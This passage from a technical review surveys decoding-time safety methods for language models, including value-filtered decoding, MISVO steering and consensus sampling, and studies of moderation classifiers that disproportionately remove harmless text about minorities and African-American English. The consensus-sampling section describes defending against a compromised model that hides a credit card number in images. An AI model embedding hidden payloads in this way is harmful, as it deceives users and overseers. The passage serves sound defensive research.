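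Ahmed and colleagues list further weaknesses of sequential Monte Carlo. The number of particles it needs can grow exponentially, and after a few steps a handful of particles may hold nearly all the weight. Redrawing the particles then fills the set with copies of the same few beginnings, so a correction meant to restore the right distribution can reduce the variety of a batch of answers.

### A test with toxic text

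Ahmed and colleagues' method re-estimates V at each token. It uses a small word-filling model to draft a rough continuation for each of the most likely next tokens. A toxicity classifier scores each draft, and the method uses the score's gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the text, to approximate the average over similar continuations. It then multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance of a non-toxic ending and rescales, as in the exact formula.

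They tested it on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 openings, half of them toxic, from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and sampled ten short continuations of each. The comparison included best-of-N, which draws several continuations and returns the one the classifier rates least toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, Llama 3 70B.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
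|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 37.25% | 12.18 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 8.00 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75% | 15.46 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' method | 0.25% | 14.88 |

The reduction in toxicity is large, but the same classifier did the steering and the scoring, which inflates the measured improvement for both methods that used it. Best-of-N also differs from exact filtering, because it selects the safest candidate rather than accepting any safe one, and so shifts probability among harmless answers too. Mudgal and colleagues use log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper limit on its KL divergence. This limit is 1.40 nats for ten candidates, whereas exactly removing the unsafe outputs when they make up a tenth of the total gives a divergence of 0.11 nats.

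Perplexity rose by 22 percent with the new method and 27 percent with best-of-N. It is unclear how much of this increase was unavoidable, because the comparison did not include exact filtering. Exact filtering would have taken little compute for most of these prompts, since 63 percent produced no toxic continuation in ten tries. Low perplexity also doesn't indicate fidelity. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling, had the lowest perplexity because it produced repetitive text.

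## Trading safety against fidelity during generation

Exact filtering evaluates finished answers, so it needs no adjustable setting. A method that steers tokens has to predict whether an unfinished answer will be harmful. If it intervenes on weak signs of danger, it prevents more harm but also changes more answers that would have been safe. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding so that developers can limit these unnecessary interventions in advance.

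### A cut-off on the value function

The value function V gives the chance that the unmodified model, p, would finish a partly written answer safely. At every step, value-filtered decoding solves a small constrained problem:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to q(token) = 0 wherever V(prefix + token) < c

Here q is the new next-token distribution and c is the cut-off. The identity behind exact filtering gives the unique solution, which is to keep every token whose value is at least c, remove the others and rescale, so the remaining tokens keep their old proportions. The exponential tilt, by contrast, changes the odds between any two tokens whose values differ, even if both are very likely to lead to a safe ending.

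In the experiments, the algorithm worked like this:

1. Draw one token from the unmodified model and estimate V with that token added.
2. If the estimate reaches c, keep the token.
3. If not, draw 39 more tokens and keep the first one that reaches c.
4. If all 40 fail, use the one with the highest estimate.
5. Repeat until the answer ends.

Step 4 is a fallback that lets through a token below the cut-off. The fallback rate stayed below 10 percent, except at the most aggressive setting on one dataset, where it was about 70 percent.

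The trade-off between safety and fidelity arises because real value estimates are uncertain. Under an exact value function, a finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so any cut-off above zero would block the last step into an unsafe answer, as long as some first token clears the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would divert the text earlier without making finished answers safer. In practice, even in the last quarter of an answer, Einbinder and colleagues' classifier caught only 59 to 76 percent of unsafe answers with a threshold of 0.5, depending on the dataset. A higher cut-off catches more of them but also stops more safe answers.

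### A limit on unnecessary interventions

The filter disturbs a safe answer if V falls below c at any point while the unmodified model is writing it. Einbinder and colleagues bound the probability of this with an argument about fair games. Take one prompt with a safe rate of p₀, and define

S = (probability of the text so far among unsafe answers) / (probability of the text so far among safe answers)

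By Bayes' rule, S equals [(1 − V)/V] × [p₀/(1 − p₀)]. Before the first token, V is p₀, so S is 1. Among answers that end safely, the expected value of S after the next token equals its current value. This is because each possible next token multiplies S by the token's probability among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. Averaging over safe answers multiplies each ratio by its denominator, which leaves only the probabilities among unsafe answers, and these add up to one.

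A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich: starting with 1 and never going into debt, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. V falls below c exactly when S rises above [(1 − c)/c] × [p₀/(1 − p₀)], so

P(V ever falls below c, given a safe answer) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

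If every prompt has a 90 percent safe rate, the second factor is 1/9. A cut-off of 0.2 makes the first factor 1/4, so the filter alters at most 2.8 percent of safe answers. A cut-off of 0.5 makes it 1, which gives 11.1 percent. The bound holds for answers of any length, but it weakens quickly on riskier prompts:

| Safe rate of the prompt | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
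| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average (1 − p₀)/p₀ over safe answers. This average equals the overall unsafe rate divided by the overall safe rate, so the figures for 90 percent apply to any mixture that is 90 percent safe overall. But these figures can hide large differences between prompts, since answers to prompts that never lead to harm don't change, while harmless answers to borderline prompts may change often.

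### Calibration when the value is an estimate

The proof requires the exact V, whose current value always equals its average value one token later. A classifier's estimates don't have this property. They can dip through estimation error alone, and a long answer gives them hundreds of chances to fall below the cut-off. Einbinder and colleagues' classifier ranked partial answers well, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20 on average. With errors that large, a nominal cut-off of 0.2 is a poor guide to how many safe answers the filter will alter.

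Conformal calibration, a statistical technique for setting thresholds from held-out data, avoids the problem by counting how often the filter would have intervened:

1. Collect answers from the unmodified model and keep the safe ones.
2. Record the lowest estimate that each answer reaches at any point.
3. Choose the highest cut-off that leaves no more than a permitted share of these minimums below it.

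For a target rate α and n safe answers, the number of minimums allowed below the cut-off is (n + 1)α, rounded down, minus one. About 860 of the 1,000 held-out answers for one dataset were safe, so a target of 5 percent allows 42. If new safe answers come from the same source as the calibration answers, the filter disturbs each with a probability of at most α, however poor the classifier is. A poor classifier leads to a lower cut-off and less protection from harm. In the experiments, the measured rate of disturbed safe answers followed α closely.

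This guarantee is also an average. With α at 5 percent, the filter could rewrite every safe answer about a subject that makes up 3 percent of safe answers and still meet its target. The guarantee no longer holds if users ask different questions from those in the calibration set.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 4 E4B on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets with many requests for harmful help. They trained the value classifier, a small network that reads the model's hidden states, on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. They compared their method with unmodified sampling and with three other token-level methods, the tilt (controlled decoding), ARGS and CARDS. ARGS adds a multiple of V to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, while CARDS accepts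 or rejects tokens with a probability that depends on their value. All the token-level methods used the same value estimates.

Each point on the resulting curves is an average over 500 prompts. At similar levels of safety, value filtering produced answers that were clearly more similar to the unmodified model's than any other method did. Its advantage in helpfulness was much smaller, and it had none on PKU-SafeRLHF.

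The paper's supplementary results show more clearly how much a given α improves safety. Without the filter, 84 percent of answers were safe on HH-RLHF and 86 percent on BeaverTails.

| Target α | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
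| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, the filter changed about one answer in six and made no measurable difference to safety. Raising the safe rate on HH-RLHF by about ten points required accepting interventions on up to 45 percent of safe answers. The method lets developers control fidelity, but with this classifier a useful gain in safety still requires a large loss of fidelity.

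Some interventions also made answers worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested legal projects, while the filtered model began to describe how to make one. An exact value function would guarantee that answers are safer on average, but not that each answer is safer than the original.

The judge's instructions count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful, so some of the fall in the "helpful" column is what the filter is meant to produce. The differences are also small compared with the standard errors of 3.5 points.

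### One model as labeller and judge

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the answers used to train the value classifier, judged the safety and helpfulness of the final answers, and was one of the models tested. The classifier can therefore learn the judge's mistakes, which the evaluation would then score as correct. In a check on 280 answers, the judge agreed with Einbinder and colleagues' own labels 91.4 percent of the time, after they repeatedly revised its instructions to improve agreement. Since all the methods used the same estimates, the shared judge casts more doubt on the absolute safe rates than on the ranking of the methods.

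The judge's labels also determine which interventions count as unnecessary. Under its instructions, an answer is unsafe if it names a slur, even as an example of offensive language, or describes criminals' tactics in usable detail, even to help people avoid them. If the filter removes such an answer, the intervention doesn't count towards α.

### Shared random numbers

The similarity scores depend on whether the filtered and unfiltered runs used the same random numbers. Einbinder and colleagues don't say whether they did, but the results suggest so. Independent samples would almost never reproduce a long answer word for word, yet up to 85 percent of the filtered answers were identical to the originals. In five of the six printed examples, the two answers also begin with the same words before they diverge.

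Sharing random numbers suits a method meant to leave most answers unchanged, but it complicates the comparison with other methods. Those methods changed every answer, partly because of how they sample. ARGS at its weakest setting nearly always takes the most likely token, so its answer would differ from a randomly sampled one even if safety played no role. Some of the gap in similarity therefore comes from matching random draws rather than a closer output distribution. Comparing two independent samples from the unmodified model would show how much of the gap this explains, but the paper doesn't include that baseline.

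### Errors in the value estimates

A cut-off should be less sensitive than a tilt to moderate errors in V, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold c. If every estimate is within η of the truth, the tilted next-token distribution can be off by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation. With η = 0.1, that bound is 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. The cut-off's error is zero if no tokens have values within η of c, but it can be large if much of the probability lies there.

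To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates, up to twice their normal spread. Value-filtered decoding gave safer answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead without noise, and its lead didn't grow consistently with more noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its safe rate fell from 93.5 to 87.5 percent at the highest noise level, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5 percent. The two methods also used settings from very different points in their ranges, with α at 0.85 on that dataset and the tilt at its weakest. The results don't show how many safe answers the filter altered because of the noise.

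### Charging for changes in the distribution

A method can penalize every change it makes instead of forbidding tokens. MISVO, introduced in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a vector to the model's last hidden state at each position, just before the model turns that state into scores for the possible next tokens. The model's weights stay fixed. For each prompt, MISVO samples a batch of answers, scores them with a reward function, adjusts the vectors to raise the expected reward minus this penalty, and repeats. It returns the best answer found.

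A natural penalty would be the KL divergence from the unmodified model over whole answers. That is hard to optimise because changing one token changes all the text that may follow. Entesari and colleagues use an approximation for small changes:

KL(steered‖unmodified) ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in token scores

The variance weights each token by its original probability. If two tokens are equally likely and steering raises the score of one by 0.2, the penalty is 0.005 nats, very close to the true divergence. If the boosted token had a probability of only 0.001, the same increase would give a penalty of about 0.00002 nats, 250 times less. A penalty on the length of the steering vector doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it might be the same for two vectors even if one barely changes the output and the other transforms it.

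MISVO had the highest average reward, or tied for it, in six of seven combinations of model and task. The tasks were answering questions in a way people would prefer and writing code that passes tests, so the results say nothing directly about safety. For one small model, Entesari and colleagues also measured the divergence on 100 prompts:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
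| Best of 256 unmodified samples | 8.89 | not measured |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| The same steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, a rival steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Penalty estimated directly from KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The penalty reduced the divergence by more than two thirds, and the reward still rose. But MISVO is "minimally invasive" only in a relative sense, because its divergence was still 47.5 nats. Choosing the best of 256 samples has a divergence of at most 4.5 nats, about a tenth as much, by the best-of-N formula quoted earlier. The comparison is rough because MISVO's figure is a sum of next-token divergences along texts the unmodified model wrote, and the steered model may write different ones. The approximation is also reliable only for small interventions. Entesari and colleagues' diversity score counts repeated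 phrases within an answer, so it doesn't measure whether the steered answers became more like one another.

### Consensus sampling

Both methods assume that someone can recognise a harmful answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers harms that inspection can't reveal, such as a message hidden in an image. It replaces the single unmodified model with several, an unknown subset of which is safe.

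With k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, the procedure is:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and a compromised model proposes an answer that it gives a probability of 0.3 and the other two give 0.0001. The procedure accepts the answer about one time in a thousand. If all three models give the answer the same probability, the procedure always accepts it.

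Kalai and colleagues prove that, with R rounds of sampling, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe" and whatever the other models do. More rounds make an answer more likely but loosen this limit. The number of rounds needed depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which equals one minus their total variation distance. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9 to the power R, or about 35 percent after 10 rounds and 12 percent after 20.

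This requirement is hard to meet for long answers. Their total variation approaches 1, so the overlap shrinks towards zero and the procedure almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers.

A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The method never returned one of those images. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the two safe sources were the same model and the compromised source assigned its own image a probability of one.

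Consensus sampling also changes the composition of outputs. It samples answers in proportion to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to them, so with three models and s equal to 2, it never returns an answer that only one model would produce. This excludes harmless specialities along with hidden attacks, because the method can't distinguish between them. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, since the only model with a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one.

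### Whether fidelity is the right goal

Fidelity is valuable because a safety score leaves out most of what makes an answer good. Nobody can list every quality worth keeping, but the unmodified model already has many of them, and staying close to it protects them without a list. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows how training GPT-2 to write "very positive" text can destroy variety. One method that pursued only a high score produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. A standard reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the unmodified model, did better, but two sentences still made up 80 percent of its output.

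A faithful intervention also preserves the unmodified model's faults. Khalifa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4 percent of the time. A safety filter with perfect fidelity would keep that share, and correcting it would reduce fidelity. The unmodified model is a useful reference for fluency and competence, but a poor standard where it has such faults.

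KL divergence also barely changes when rare content is lost. Deleting a category that makes up 0.1 percent of a model's output, which might be every answer about a rare disease or a small religious community, produces a divergence of −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. Raising the share of women's biographies from 7.4 to 50 percent produces a divergence of at least 0.65 nats, as much as deleting 48 percent of the model's output. Ranked by KL divergence alone, removing the rare category would look about 650 times better than correcting the imbalance.

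A low divergence is good evidence that common kinds of answers have kept roughly their old shares. It doesn't show that those shares were right or that rare kinds of answers survived. Checking either requires naming the categories that matter and counting the answers in each.

### Setting the shares directly

Once someone has named the categories, a developer can also set targets for them. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) point out that bias is a property of a collection of outputs, so methods that judge one output at a time can't correct it. A single biography isn't biased just because it is about a man, and forcing every biography to be about a woman would only create a new bias.

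Their method, Generation with Distributional Control, combines chosen shares with fidelity. The developer specifies features and how often each should appear, such as "about a woman" in 50 percent of outputs. Among all distributions that meet these targets, the method aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the unmodified model, which has the form

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp[λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …]

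Each f is a feature, equal to 1 if the output has it and 0 if it doesn't, and each λ is a number chosen to reach the target. If the only target is 50 percent women, each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as likely and each biography of a man 0.54 times as likely. Within each group, the relative probabilities of the biographies stay the same.

Exact filtering is the special case where the only target is that 100 percent of outputs are safe. In the earlier storytelling example, where filtering a pool reduced the share of crime stories, a developer could also set a target for each genre equal to its share before filtering. The best distribution then removes the unsafe stories and keeps the mix of genres. The genre targets add only 0.022 nats of divergence.

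The formula describes the target, but nobody can sample from it directly, so Khalifa and colleagues train a model to approximate it. They draw samples from the unmodified model and adjust the λs until the reweighted samples match the desired shares. Then they update the model's weights, giving each sample an importance equal to its target probability divided by its current one. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the model supplying the samples, it takes over that role. The results moved in the right direction but often fell well short:

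| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (trained separately) | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

A model trained to produce biographies only of scientists, half of them women, reached 74.7 percent scientists and 28.8 percent women. A method that fell similarly short of a 100 percent safety target would still need a separate safety filter.

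More recent work gets closer to its targets. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to a prompt, counted how many fell into each category, and rewarded answers from categories below their target share. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When the target was an equal share for each language, the mathematics results came very close to it.

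Without such targets, training only for correct answers pushed the model towards one language. Which language was partly arbitrary, since it was Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on another. Controlling the language shares lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points compared with training only for correct answers. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the model solves problems better in some languages than in others.

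Developers still have to choose the target shares. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests real-world statistics and equal shares as targets for descriptions of people in different occupations. For race and sentiment it uses only equal shares, because it has no real-world figures. Matching the statistics reproduces existing inequalities, but equal shares can misrepresent the world, and developers can't determine mathematically which is better.

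Rare content remains a problem here too. Kulkarni and colleagues report that some runs reduced a category they wanted to keep to less than 2 percent of answers. Once all 16 answers to a prompt belong to the same category, each gets the same reward for balance, so the reward no longer helps restore the missing categories. A category with a share of 0.1 percent would appear in only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers, so training could seldom protect it.

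## Classifier errors that remove safe text about some groups

Exact filtering preserves whatever its classifier accepts. If the classifier wrongly rejects harmless text about some subjects more often than about others, those subjects make up a smaller share of the output, with no gain in safety.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 stories, exact filtering reduced the share of crime stories from 30 to 21.1 percent. If the classifier catches every unsafe story but also rejects 20 percent of the safe crime stories, it keeps 144 of the 180 safe crime stories, plus 475 dramas and 200 comedies. The share of crime stories then falls to 144 out of 819, or 17.6 percent. The wrongly rejected stories account for the additional 3.5-point drop.

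In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the general formula. With p for the unmodified model and s(y) for the classifier's estimate that text y is safe, filtering samples from

q(y) ∝ p(y) × s(y)

For a yes-or-no filter, s is 1 or 0, and the earlier rule for a topic's new share applies with the accepted fraction in place of the safe fraction. Errors that are equally common in every genre cancel out, so a classifier that rejected 20 percent of safe stories in each genre would leave crime's share at 21.1 percent.

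The uneven error raises KL divergence only slightly, from 0.157 to 0.200 nats, but the 36 wrongly rejected stories might be all the crime stories told in a particular dialect. Redrawing until every request has an acceptable story would keep crime at 30 percent, but it wouldn't restore those stories.

### How a classifier learns the wrong cues

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) describes two ways this training data leads classifiers to flag harmless text. Many annotators don't know African-American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, and mistake harmless sentences in it for toxic ones. Because much real abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also unusually common in toxic comments.

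The second effect can be very strong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on such data makes fewer mistakes if it treats the word as evidence of hate, but this rule stops working when the classifier judges a chatbot's answer to a question about Islam.

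Statisticians call such a link a spurious correlation, and it need not involve identity. Zheng and colleagues imagine a forum where abusive posts contain more grammatical errors. A classifier that learned this cue would miss abuse that a language model wrote in perfect grammar. It would probably also penalize harmless text in dialects with nonstandard grammar.

Classifier errors also affect methods other than filtering. Token-level steering with the same classifier lowers the probability of the same words, and training only on text the classifier accepts gives the model fewer examples of them.

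### The first experiments on detoxified models

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from 2019. All four relied on the same labelled news comments:

- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states during generation.
- GeDi combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
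- Output filtering is best-of-N with ten continuations.

The researchers then measured perplexity, or how improbable human-written tweets were under the modified model. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English (their term for the variety associated with white Americans) and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times as much perplexity on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and the ratio climbed to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength. Some of the overall rise in perplexity came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets.

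Crowdworkers also compared the modified models' continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT also reduced fluency, and quality was consistently worse on prompts in African-American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often for African-American English prompts as for white-aligned ones.

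*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* extended the question to the data that a model learns from. Researchers at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained new versions after removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold left 22 percent of the documents. Loss per token rose on every kind of text they tested, but not equally:

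| Texts compared | Loss without filtering | Larger rise after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male actors | 3.414 and 3.412 | Female actors |
| Hispanic Americans and European Americans | 3.46 and 3.68 | Hispanic Americans |
| Tweets in African-American and white-aligned English | 5.53 and 4.77 | African-American English |

Filtering widened the gap in loss between dialects and created one between text about female actors and text about male actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Less training data could explain a general rise in loss, but it doesn't obviously explain why the changes differed between groups.

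The same researchers filtered finished outputs, drawing up to four per prompt. The loss gaps were small and similar for all groups, between 0.09 and 0.13, but this is weak evidence of fairness because of the bound on loss per token described earlier.

After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2 percent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also flagged toxic continuations for 22 percent of African-American English prompts and 14 percent of white-aligned prompts, while human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both. A developer who kept filtering until Perspective's scores reached zero would end up removing mainly harmless text.

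### Fewer mentions and worse text

A model can mention a group less often, or it can write worse text about the group or in its dialect. These losses need separate measurements, because either can occur without the other.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, counted mentions. Their "self-detoxification" method gives GPT-2 Large toxic prompts and trains a smaller model on the abusive text that results. During normal generation, it takes the original model's most likely next tokens and favours those to which the toxic model gives low probability. They counted outputs containing any word from a list of minority terms:

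| Method | Story prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.030% | 0.151% |
| Self-detoxification | 0.014% | 0.082% |
| PPLM | 0.000% | 0.048% |

Coverage fell by about half with self-detoxification and by more with PPLM, but the numbers are tiny. With 5,000 prompts of each kind, 0.151 percent is about eight texts and 0.030 percent is fewer than two. The count also includes hateful mentions, so part of the fall on toxic prompts may be what the method is meant to achieve. No classifier judges the outputs, so false alarms can't be the direct cause. More likely, the toxic model learned from abuse that named minorities, so steering away from that model also made the names of those minorities less likely to appear.

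The makers of the C4 training dataset removed every page containing a word from a block list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with and without that step. An automatic dialect classifier found 447,032 documents in African-American English among 395 million without the block list, and 280,604 among 365 million with it. The block list therefore removed 37 percent of the documents in the dialect but only about 8 percent of all documents, and the dialect's share fell by a third. These figures are rough because native speakers who checked a sample saw no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts.

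The native speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts to be inappropriate or stereotyped, so the block list partly worked as intended. But they still considered 28.9 percent of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5 percent stereotyped, and they disagreed heavily with one another on both questions. The block list also changed the grammar of the remaining texts. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was among the most common features of the dialect before filtering and much less common afterward. Counting documents would not reveal this change, and a model trained on the filtered text could produce the dialect at a normal rate but in an unnatural form.

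Average quality ratings can also miss such losses. In a DeepMind study, raters' scores for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed by at most 4 percent after detoxification, but the study used general web prompts. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the larger decline in quality by evaluating the dialects separately.

### Tests of current classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows how often each service flagged harmless text from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, and Civil Comments, a dataset of real comments on news sites. The researchers also sorted a sample of the false alarms by apparent cause.

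| Service | Harmless ToxiGen flagged | Harmless news comments flagged | False alarms from a neutral identity word | False alarms from dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 20% | 7% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 18% | 1% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 27% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 15% | 7% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 6% | 5% |

The last two columns are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how often speakers of a dialect would encounter an error. The rates were very high for some groups. Of 200 toxic and 200 harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones.

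A cleaner test changes only the identity word in a sentence. Replacing the majority-group word with "gay" raised the hate score of harmless sentences by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for women and Black people had fairly small effects, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in this test.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, ranked the services in the opposite order, with OpenAI's the least fair of four and Google's the fairest. Both studies can be right about what they measured. Achara and Chhabra mainly compared how often each service flagged real comments about different groups, and these rates may differ partly because some groups attract more abuse. A service that flags nearly every comment also looks fair by this measure, and Google's flagged more than half of the harmless news comments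 in the other audit. Both studies found that sexual orientation is a particular problem.

The bias also appears in guardrails, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on web sentences that mention gender. The table shows the share that each one flagged:

| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
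|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These figures cannot be read as false-alarm rates, because every sentence had already triggered at least one filter for pretraining data and some were surely harmful. Sentences about transgender people also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary more often (76.8 percent, against 48.5 percent for cisgender people), which could explain part of the difference. The same problem weakens the most dramatic result, that Llama-Guard-3 flagged 95.9 percent of sentences mentioning Central Americans. Of those sentences, 99.3 percent contained a listed sexual term, so the high rate is probably due more to pornographic web pages in the sample than to the mention of Central Americans.

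Two annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of the guardrail-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. This figure may overstate the guardrail's false alarms, because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases and the annotators were deciding whether to delete text from training data. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls, for example, which a chatbot's guardrail might reasonably block.

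Some developers use general-purpose models as moderators instead. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that five open models wrongly flagged between 10 and 85 percent of harmless items. The most lenient, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Hu's averages don't separate groups, but they show how much the choice of classifier matters, even apart from bias.

The best recent evidence on dialect comes from training-data filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than mainstream English. The bias also appears in reward models, which score answers during preference training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4 percent less accurately on texts in African-American English and often scored those texts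 lower.

Dialect bias also has sources other than safety measures. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models preferred standard English continuations even after text in African American English. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards adapted its style to the dialect more strongly than the normal version did, giving simpler explanations.

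Evidence on other languages is more limited and points to both kinds of error. Achara and Chhabra cite a 2023 finding by Nogara and colleagues that Perspective moderates German content more than content in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English, but this finding concerns missed harm rather than the removal of harmless text.

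### What the proposed remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is better training data. If 850 of the 1,000 training sentences containing "gay" are hateful, adding 700 harmless ones makes the word equally common in both classes. Developers can also tell annotators which dialect a text is in, so they don't mistake unfamiliar usage for abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues supported better annotation but warned that it costs more, and they considered the debiasing methods of 2021 far from perfect.

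Balancing a list of identity words also leaves related words unbalanced. Hartmann and colleagues found that "israeli" and "mohammed" contributed to false alarms too. Google's service made many errors on text about Muslims but showed little bias when the researchers swapped the identity words, so other words that appear alongside them may cause the errors.

Invariant learning tries to remove spurious cues without a list of them. Zheng and colleagues divide the training data into "environments" in which a misleading cue should have different strengths, then penalise the classifier for performing unevenly across them. One way they divide the data is to train a preliminary classifier on information about each comment other than its text. This classifier can only succeed by using spurious links, so they group the comments by its predictions.

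In an artificial test, toxic comments were ungrammatical in the training data, while harmless comments were ungrammatical in the test data. Ordinary training gave 6 percent accuracy, and the best invariant classifier reached 16 percent, which is better but still far worse than guessing.

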